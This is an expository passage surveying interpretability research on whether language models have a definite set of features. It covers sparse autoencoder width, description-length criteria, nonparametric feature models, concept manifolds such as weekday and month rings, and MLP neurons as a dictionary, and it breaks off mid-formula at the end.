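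Smith also questions whether a longer catalogue means a better understanding. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system. Similarly, a dictionary of 1,000 coloured, textured shapes would be accurate, but a reader might not notice that it contains only ten colours.

Smith holds that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated these latents suggested narrower meanings. A researcher studying grammar and one cataloguing latents could therefore reasonably describe the same latent at different levels of detail.

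### One concept, many directions

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe another way in which the number of directions could exceed the number of concepts. If a network represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, it can't distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck. It could solve this by transforming one of the vectors with a matrix $A$ before adding them:

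$$r = x + Ay .$$

Here $x$ describes the animal on top and $y$ the animal underneath. Suppose both are sparse sums of the same $m$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$. If $A$ is random, the transformed directions $Av_i$ are nearly perpendicular to the originals, so an SAE would probably find $2m$ directions, two for each of the $m$ concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. The number of features therefore depends on whether we count concepts or directions.

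A network could also give each ordered pair of $m$ concepts its own direction. There would then be $m^2$ possible directions, or 100 million for 10,000 concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas see signs of something similar in Bricken and colleagues' SAE, which had one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in text about poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. Many combinations would be too rare to find. If "inspiring" and "architecture" each occurred independently in one text in 10,000, "inspiring architecture" would occur in one in 100 million.

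This argument shows that the size of a dictionary can be misleading, but it doesn't show that the network has no basic parts. In the example, the network has exactly $m$ concepts and one matrix, and a researcher who found the matrix could match each direction with its echo. Wattenberg and Viégas hope that factoring combined features this way will reveal the primitive ones. They call their arguments conjectural and suggest testing them by looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many redundant latents.

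### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing an SAE by the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for each activation, which lists the active latents and their strengths. Among all SAEs whose error is below a set tolerance, the best is the one with the shortest total message. For an SAE with $D$ latents, of which $L_0$ are active, the code for one activation takes at most about

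$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to say which latent is active. A wider SAE usually needs fewer active latents to reach the same error, but each one takes more bits to identify.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a code length of 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest code, but it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two lose nothing.

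The total description length also includes the decoder. At 8 bits per number, this SAE's decoder takes about 154 million bits, which is 154 bits per token for a million tokens but only 0.15 for a billion. With a large dataset, the best width therefore depends mostly on the trade-off within the code. The decoder's size matters again if the dictionary grows with the data. With one atom for each of a billion tokens, each code would take less than 40 bits, but every token would add 768 numbers to the decoder, so the dictionary would save nothing.

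Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments or points, and wide SAEs with few active latents learned nearly whole digits. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

The criterion gives a definite answer only after the researcher sets the tolerance. The table shows this for the eight GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained. It lists the SAE with the shortest code at each tolerance, calculated from the formula with 7 bits per strength.

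| Largest error allowed | Width with the shortest code | Bits per token |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.75 | 768 | 584 |
| 2.00 | 3,072 | 788 |
| 1.50 | 12,288 | 904 |
| 1.25 | 49,152 | 958 |
| 1.15 | 98,304 | 1,035 |

The comparison is rough because Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty at every width, while a full search would vary it. But the calculation doesn't determine how much error to allow.

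The number of features also depends on the data. Suppose two on-off features each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE could use one latent for each, or add a third for inputs that have both. The third latent always reduces the average number of active latents. If the features are independent, they occur together in 1% of inputs, and an efficient code takes 0.94 bits per input with two latents and 0.95 with three. If they occur together in 8% of inputs, the code still takes 0.94 bits with two latents but only 0.69 with three. Judged by code length, the same network could therefore have two features on one collection of texts and three on another.

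In the example of colours and shapes, the result also depends on the code. Naming two of six parts takes $2\log_2 6 \approx 5.2$ bits, and naming one of nine combinations takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$, so the combinations give a shorter total description on a large dataset. But if the sender and receiver agree to name one colour and then one shape, the parts take $2\log_2 3$ bits, which equals $\log_2 9$. The six parts then give the shorter total description because their dictionary is smaller. Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar point about hierarchies. It takes fewer bits to say whether something is an animal and, if it is, whether it is a bird, than to use separate latents for birds and for all other animals.

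### A model with no fixed number of features

The Indian buffet process is a standard statistical model in which each data point has a few features but the total number of features has no limit. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) contrasts it with the usual practice of trying several numbers of features and keeping the best, which assumes that one finite representation is correct. *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* (Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich, 2006) argues that this assumption may be unreasonable. A patient's symptoms, for example, may depend on known diseases, on any number of genetic and environmental factors, and on diseases that nobody has identified.

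The name refers to the apparently endless lunch buffets of London's Indian restaurants. Customers represent data points, such as activations, and dishes represent features. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, $\alpha$ on average. Customer $i$ takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability $m_k/i$, where $m_k$ is the number who took it, and then tries some new dishes, $\alpha/i$ on average. After $N$ customers, the expected number of dishes tried is

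$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right) = \alpha H_N \approx \alpha(\ln N + 0.577),$$

where $H_N$ is the $N$-th harmonic number.

Every customer still takes $\alpha$ dishes on average, so the data stay sparse. With $\alpha = 10$, the expected total number of dishes tried is about 144 after a million customers and 213 after a billion, and each further tenfold increase in customers adds about 23. The millionth customer has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying a new dish, so the total could easily seem to have stopped growing.

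Ghahramani and colleagues add a second parameter, $\beta$, that changes how often data points share features without changing how many features each point has. With ten features per data point, the expected total number of features after a million samples is about 38 for $\beta = 0.2$ and about 615 for $\beta = 5$. We can therefore infer little about the total number of features from the number active at one time.

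Statisticians turn this into a method for learning dictionaries by using the beta process, which gives each feature its own probability of being active. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Related Time Series via the Beta Process* (2011) credits Thibaux and Jordan with showing that the Indian buffet process follows from the beta process, which the paper uses to find behaviours that several time series share. In beta-process dictionary learning, each data point is a sum of atoms plus noise, $x = Az + \text{noise}$. Each coefficient is $z_k = b_k w_k$, where the switch $b_k$ is 0 or 1 and $w_k$ is the atom's strength.

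The researcher sets a high upper limit $K$ on the number of atoms, and the algorithm estimates the atoms, their strengths and their probabilities of being active. Under a common version of the prior, the expected number of active atoms per data point is $\alpha/(1 + \alpha/K)$. With $\alpha = 10$, this is 9.9 for $K = 1{,}000$ and almost exactly 10 for $K = 100{,}000$. Once $K$ is high enough, raising it therefore makes little difference, and many atoms may stay unused. Nothing similar limits the effect of widening an SAE, because training can use the extra latents to split features already found.

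Griffiths and Ghahramani tested a simpler version in which each feature is either present or absent. When they generated 100 noisy images from four patterns, the algorithm inferred four features. They also tested it on 100 photographs of up to four objects, which were placed by hand, so their positions varied slightly. The algorithm inferred about seven features from these, though the four most common ones perfectly indicated which objects were present. A model with no preset limit on the number of features can therefore find a small, correct set, but it can also find more features than there are objects.

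Fitting a model with an Indian buffet process prior to a language model's activations would not show that its features are unlimited, because the prior itself makes the expected number of features grow with the data. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) describes a variant in which that number approaches a finite limit. The view that features depend on resolution also departs further from the case for atoms than the Indian buffet process does. The process allows infinitely many features, but each is definite and none splits into finer ones as more data arrive, so it describes a network with infinitely many atoms rather than one with no preferred atoms.

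### Does the network have preferred parts?

The main reply to this view is that having several good descriptions of a network does not show that the network has no preferred parts. In the example of colours and shapes, the activations satisfy

$$\text{blue square} - \text{blue circle} = \text{red square} - \text{red circle},$$

along with similar equations for the other colours and shapes. The nine activations therefore span only five dimensions, whereas nine unrelated directions could span nine. A dictionary of combinations makes this pattern harder to see, but the pattern is still there. Researchers could also test whether later layers respond to blue in the same way for every shape. If they do, the network treats colour as a separate part, whichever dictionary describes the activations more briefly.

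The description-length criterion faces a related objection. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* argues that a model's true features should be a property of its weights and recognisable without the full dataset. The shortest description changes with the choice of texts even when the weights stay the same, so it cannot by itself identify such features. The criterion may still help if a true dictionary exists. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues, using synthetic data, had found irregularities in a similar measure at the correct number of features. Smith, however, knew of no evidence, even in toy models, that SAEs converge on a set of true features at some width.

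Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the number of active latents in an SAE has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong value fails to separate the model's underlying features. If they are right, researchers can't choose this number freely, because a value that suits a particular task could still give a false picture of the network. But they assume that there are underlying features to separate, which is part of what is in dispute.

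Smith later wrote that the essay should have been more confident and called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. Smith still considers one version easier to defend, in which a network works mainly with atoms that need not match human concepts. Doubts about whether "dog" is simpler than "greyhound" do not affect that version, because a network could have a definite list of atoms even if no one has words for them.

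## The case that the basic units are continuous manifolds

On this view, a network may have a finite list of features, but some of them are manifolds along which a quantity such as hue or time of year varies continuously. An atom has one direction and varies only in strength, while each position on a curved manifold has its own direction, so an SAE that uses its atoms one at a time cannot reproduce the curve exactly with a finite number of them. Wider SAEs would then keep splitting the manifold into finer latents, even though it is a single object in the network.

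### Sums of curved sets

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call their version of this view an additive mixture of manifolds. There are $m$ manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_m$, and each activation is a sum

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(p_i), \qquad p_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on the input, $p_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ turns that position into a vector in activation space.

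The ordinary dictionary is a special case. If each position is a nonnegative number $z_i$ and $f_i(z_i) = z_i a_i$, the sum becomes $Az$, and every manifold is a straight ray from the origin. A ray and a circle are both one-dimensional, because a single number gives the position on either, but the circle spans a plane. We therefore need two numbers to describe a manifold, the number of coordinates that give a position on it and the number of dimensions it spans. These are one and one for an atom, one and two for a circle, one and three for a helix, and two and three for a sphere.

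Bhalla and colleagues use this model to define precisely what it would mean for an SAE to find a manifold, and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

### Rings and curves in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known examples in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction. A circle does not split in either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

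To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In three of the groups from GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they didn't find more interpretable examples, so their search doesn't establish how common manifolds are.

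Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems correctly and 125 of 144 month problems. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore held most of the information the model needed for the sum. GPT-2 has similar circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

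This evidence doesn't show that the circle is continuous, because the activations sat in seven clusters, one for each day, with nothing between them. Seven isolated points even partly fit the definition of a reducible feature, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data if all days are equally common. Engels and colleagues therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations moved towards Sunday for the early phrase and towards Tuesday for the late one, as they would if the circle represented time continuously.

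Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts with many more values. They filled templates such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with 150 temperatures, 99 ages and about 900 colours, and recorded the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Temperatures and ages lay in order along open curves, days formed a circle, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl.

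In a steering test, they divided a quantity such as temperature into successive ranges, averaged the activations within each range, and joined the averages with lines. They then shifted a single prompt's activation to evenly spaced points along these lines and recorded the probabilities of next words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" at each point. The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. This shows that the position affects the output, but it is weak evidence for a continuum, because gradually lowering a separate "cold" atom while raising a "warm" one could produce a similar result.

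### Covering a circle with directions

Take again the unit circle centred on the origin, and an SAE with $N$ evenly spaced directions. If only one latent may be active, the error is largest halfway between neighbouring directions, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each, where it equals $\sin(\pi/N)$. If two latents may be active, three directions are enough to reproduce the circle exactly, because each point is a nonnegative combination of the directions on either side of it. At the halfway points, the two activities add up to $1/\cos(\pi/N)$.

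| Directions | Largest error, one active | Largest error, two active | Largest sum of activities, two active |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.005 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.0005 |

A circle therefore has a small, exact dictionary, but that dictionary is not unique. We can rotate the three directions by any angle and they will work just as well, which is one reason separately trained SAEs might learn different directions.

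Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the calculation to more dimensions. Suppose that a feature spans $d$ dimensions and that its activations of length $t$ fill at least a patch of the sphere of radius $t$. If at most $k$ directions may be active and $k < d$, then keeping every error below $\varepsilon$ takes at least

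$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the patch. Once $k$ reaches $d$, only $d$ directions are needed, or $d + 1$ if the coefficients cannot be negative.

At a fixed error, the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the feature's dimension. For an error of 10% and one active direction, the power is 10 for $d = 2$ and 100,000 for $d = 6$. Allowing two active directions reduces the second figure to 100. The count of active directions includes only the latents available to this feature, which could be few even in an SAE with 64 active latents, since other features need some of them.

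But the exponential bound applies only when activations vary in all $d$ dimensions, and activations on a single curve do not. The number of directions needed to cover a smooth curve of limited length grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve spans. Covering days, ages and temperatures would therefore take far fewer directions than the bound might suggest.

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that adding directions can lower a common training loss, defined as half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute activities. Take a point on the unit circle at 45 degrees to two perpendicular directions, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The best code gives each direction an activity of 0.607, for a loss of 0.131. If we add a direction that points at this point, the best code gives it an activity of 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.095. The new direction helps even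 though the original two already span the plane, because the penalty is smaller for one activity of 0.9 than for two of 0.607.

In general, if the feature's activations fill the whole sphere evenly and $\lambda$ is small enough, adding any new direction within the feature's space to a perpendicular basis lowers the average loss. Filling the spare latents with copies of the basis is not stable either, since a tiny rotation of one copy lowers the loss. The proof assumes that the activities are optimal for each input, whereas an SAE has to compute them with its encoder. It also does not show where training ends up or cover TopK SAEs, which have no $\lambda$ penalty.

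Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with known features and counted the latents that accounted for 90% of each feature's reconstruction. When they cut the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose from about 32 to 647, while the count for four-dimensional features stayed near 8.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the manifold and reproduces every point on it. Three directions around a circle come close to this. In tiling, many latents each respond to only part of the manifold. If these parts hardly overlap, as with 100 directions and only one latent active at a time, the manifold is shattered. If they overlap heavily, so that several redundant latents fire at each point and no small group is sufficient,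 the result is dilution.

They tested these ideas on 128-dimensional data built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and between 3 and 25 active at a time. For each manifold, they selected about as many latents as it had dimensions and measured how well those latents alone reproduced the manifold's contribution.

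This score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer active latents, unrelated manifolds shared latents and each manifold was shattered. With many more, the SAEs moved into dilution. The optimum is puzzling because the manifolds average 2.6 dimensions, so fully capturing four of them takes about ten active latents. The test was also easier than one on a real model would be, because the 48 manifolds span at most 126 dimensions in total and could fit into 128 dimensions without superposition.

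Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and none achieved capture. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well after the number of selected latents exceeded the manifold's dimension, which indicates dilution. Many latents did respond to limited stretches of a manifold. On the curve for years, however, some fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues interpret these latents as parts of a tiling, but separate atoms for the decade and the last digit could also explain them.

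If SAEs spread a manifold over many latents, researchers need a way to put the pieces back together. Bhalla and colleagues record each latent as $s_i = 1$ when it is active and $s_i = -1$ when it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The numbers $h_i$ adjust for how often each latent fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two latents favour or avoid firing together after accounting for the other latents. Latents that capture a manifold should have positive couplings, latents that shatter it should have negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture of both. On nine latents for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings separated the three concepts, but the similarity of the latents' directions did not. The clustering method that Engels and colleagues used could therefore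 have missed some manifolds.

Dalili and Mahdavi instead propose a subspace-aware SAE, which replaces single latents with groups of directions and limits the number of active groups. Coordinates within an active group can vary without a sparsity penalty, but a separate penalty shrinks groups that have more dimensions than they need. They prove that, for a single feature whose activations fill a sphere evenly, the best solution uses one group that spans exactly the feature's space.

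On GPT-2 Small, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active, to standard SAEs with the same 24,576 directions and 120 active. They selected a group that detected a family such as weekdays, then used its coordinates to predict which member of the family appeared in the text. The predictions were correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for up to six latents from the best standard SAE. The groups were slightly worse at reconstruction. On a scale where the original activations score 100% for next-token prediction, the groups scored 98.7% and the standard SAEs up to 99.7%. In Mistral 7B, a single group contained the whole ring of months in calendar order.

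These results suggest that some directions belong together, but a six-dimensional group can contain several separate atoms instead of one curve. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region.

### Can atoms produce the same curves?

Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. Suppose an atom for January weakens through the month while an atom for February strengthens. The activations then move from January's direction to February's, and twelve such atoms can produce a ring. The atoms' directions need not be related, because the ring comes entirely from the pattern of their activities.

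To illustrate this, they used their SAE of width 131,072 for Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector. They embedded 366 dates, such as "February 29", and kept only the activations of twelve SAE latents for months. PCA of these twelve numbers produced a ring, as PCA of the full vectors did. They did the same with eight colour latents and 374 strongly coloured hex codes, the six-character colour codes used on web pages, and again recovered the colour structure. The eight latents also responded to colours in ordinary text and in paintings.

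The demonstration shows that a few latents can produce the shapes, but not that those latents are atoms. If the network had a continuous ring and the SAE tiled it with twelve overlapping latents, their activities would also form a ring. Peng and colleagues also selected the latents and filtered the colours through exploratory inspection, so the examples don't show how often a small set of latents would work.

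The atomic postulate does rule out one type of ring, a complete circle centred on the origin. When two or more atoms may be active, any three atoms must be linearly independent, so a plane can contain at most two of them. Nonnegative sums of those two atoms fill only a wedge of the plane. Atoms from outside the plane cannot complete the circle, because each activation must have unique coefficients.

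If the circle instead lies to one side of the origin, three atoms can form a three-sided cone around it, so that every point on the circle is an exact weighted sum of the three. Engels and colleagues may well have found rings of this type, since they describe the overall structure as a cone, with intensity as a further direction. But many cones would fit the same ring, so the ring alone cannot determine the atoms. Identifying them would require other inputs in which the same atoms appear in different combinations.

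### Looking between the days

The two accounts differ most clearly about what lies between familiar values. If the weekday ring is a continuum, the points between Monday and Tuesday should represent something, such as late on Monday, and ordinary text should produce activations there. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the ring behaves like seven separate states.

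They first moved an early-layer activation around the ring in equal steps. The model's later activations and its output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. When they moved an activation near the end of the model instead, the output changed smoothly. Steering can therefore produce a smooth response even if earlier layers treat the days as distinct, which further weakens the steering evidence for continuity.

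Next they checked whether the arcs represent time of day, using prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven weekdays. Like Engels and colleagues, they found that early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, similar in size to those caused by phrases such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a separate direction from early to late changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

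The arcs could also represent uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days. This also differs from two equally active day atoms, which would produce an activation midway between the two days.

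Finally, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered. To find out why, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The activations then fell into seven clusters. The earlier text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating them around the ring.

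The weekday ring is weaker evidence for manifolds than it first appeared, because a day that keeps its direction while its strength varies is close to an atom, and the dictionary model would predict a separate direction for time of day. Seven day atoms would still have to differ outside the plane of the ring, since a plane can hold only two independent directions. Gupta and colleagues also note that weekday names contribute much of the step-like pattern in the output, and that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a natural activation.

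Weekdays are also an unusually favourable case for atoms, because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. If hue is a manifold, activations for intermediate shades should fill the gaps between named colours, and the model should respond to small changes in hue about equally everywhere. If hue is a set of atoms, there should be preferred hues, and the same ones should reappear when researchers retrain or widen the SAE. Texts that mention two colours could provide another test. A sentence about a red car under a blue sky could activate two colour atoms at once, but in the additive mixture each manifold contributes only one position to an activation.

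## The case that the network's own neurons are the dictionary

Researchers mostly use SAEs to test the other three views, which are hypotheses about activations. The fourth view starts from the model's weights, which already contain a list of directions. A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to this vector, and an MLP block then adds the result of a computation on that token alone. The MLP block's output is always a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each of its neurons.

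### A dictionary by construction

Let $x$ be the vector that enters an MLP block. In Llama and Qwen models, neuron $i$ computes the number

$$h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{where } \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

and the block adds the vector

$$h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + \dots + h_N d_N$$

to the residual stream. The weights $g_i$ and $u_i$ determine how active the neuron is, and $d_i$ is its output direction. This sum has the form of the dictionary model, with output directions in place of atoms. Unlike an SAE, it has no reconstruction error, and researchers can read the directions straight from the weights.

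An activity $h_i$ can be negative, so some researchers count each neuron as two poles, one that adds $d_i$ and one that adds $-d_i$. The website *Neuron Persona Library* shows how the open model Qwen3-8B replies when one neuron's activity at a time is raised or lowered. It lists 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, for a total of 442,368 neurons, or 884,736 poles. Within a layer, the 12,288 output directions lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

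Using more text or a wider SAE would not lengthen this list, and the list is hard to replace with another. We can double $u_i$ and halve $d_i$, or reverse the signs of both, without changing what the block computes. But we generally can't mix neurons together, because SiLU acts on each one separately. Researchers therefore call the neurons a privileged basis. The residual stream's entries are not a privileged basis, since we could rotate them all and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the model's outputs.

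However, the existence of this dictionary establishes little, because coordinate axes always form an exact dictionary if all of them may be active at once. The view is informative only if few neurons matter on each token and each neuron has a coherent role. SiLU gives zero only when its input is exactly zero, so nearly all 12,288 neurons have nonzero activity on every token. "Sparse" therefore has to mean that most activities are too small to matter.

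### Why researchers had turned away from neurons

Until recently, most interpretability researchers believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata recounts the evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

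Shi and colleagues point out that mixed neurons can result from a rotation as well as from superposition, which was the leading explanation. If two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each of the two neurons responds to both features, even though the features are perpendicular and fit into two dimensions. Mixed neurons therefore do not prove that a network has more features than neurons, although they would make neurons a poor dictionary whatever the cause.

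In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still hold the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues tested neurons by looking for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for one behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". To test a circuit $C$, they replaced the activity of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average. If $s$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

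$$\frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full preference. They also did the reverse, replacing only the neurons in the circuit, which should reduce the preference to its baseline.

For each of four sentence types, neurons were chosen using 300 pairs of sentences and tested on 40 other pairs. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to come close to a perfect score on both tests. SAE latents did no better with a circuit of similar size.

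Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they tested them against the entries of the MLP block's output, which are not a privileged basis, instead of against its neurons. Circuits built from those entries had to be about 100 times larger. The method of choosing neurons also mattered. With integrated gradients, a common way of estimating each unit's effect, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed at their values for the given input.

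They then asked a version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activity of a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

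This is good evidence that individual neurons can have specific effects, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and those neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit. The verb test also measures only the difference between the scores of "is" and "are". It misses any neuron that raises both scores equally, so 200 is not the number of neurons the model uses on a token.

### How many neurons matter on each token

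Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%.

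That result leaves out one expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that including this expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

The same study measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Dividing by the number of layers shows how far this is from the sparsity that the recovery theorems assume:

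| Model | Neurons needed per layer | Entries in the residual stream |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 270M | about 780 | 640 |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 4,600 | 5,376 |

In the smaller model, listing the important neurons takes more numbers than writing out the vector they add up to. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness condition requires any $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, so $k$ can be at most half the number of entries in the vector. The number of important neurons exceeds that limit in both models.

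The neurons could still be the right parts, because researchers can read their directions from the weights without a recovery theorem. The counts might also fall under a better pruning rule, since a neuron's activity is only a rough guide to its effect. A fair comparison with SAEs would allow both methods the same rise in loss. But these numbers are evidence against the claim that a few neurons are enough to describe everything an MLP block adds.

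### Whether a neuron has one role

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks that researchers, himself included, misread the earlier evidence, and that much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that came to respond to related inputs during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

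The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its score depends on how much weak activity the rater considers and how broad a concept the rater allows. Researchers who grade neurons therefore face Smith's question about whether "dog" is one concept or many. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with these choices and treats it as a rough guide.

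Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked with Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to mix unrelated topics if judged only by its inputs, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

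That result answers part of the older objection. But a neuron has only one output direction, so this method will tend to make neurons look more unified than a method based on inputs would. The two Johns are different people who share the output "John", so the model must use other neurons to tell them apart.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict their activity. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly lenient, because it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity, token by token, with activity simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They found that most neurons have one dominant role but some have mixed roles.

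### Parameter decomposition

Neurons are not the only parts into which the weights can be divided. If $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the output directions, then

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i e_i^\top,$$

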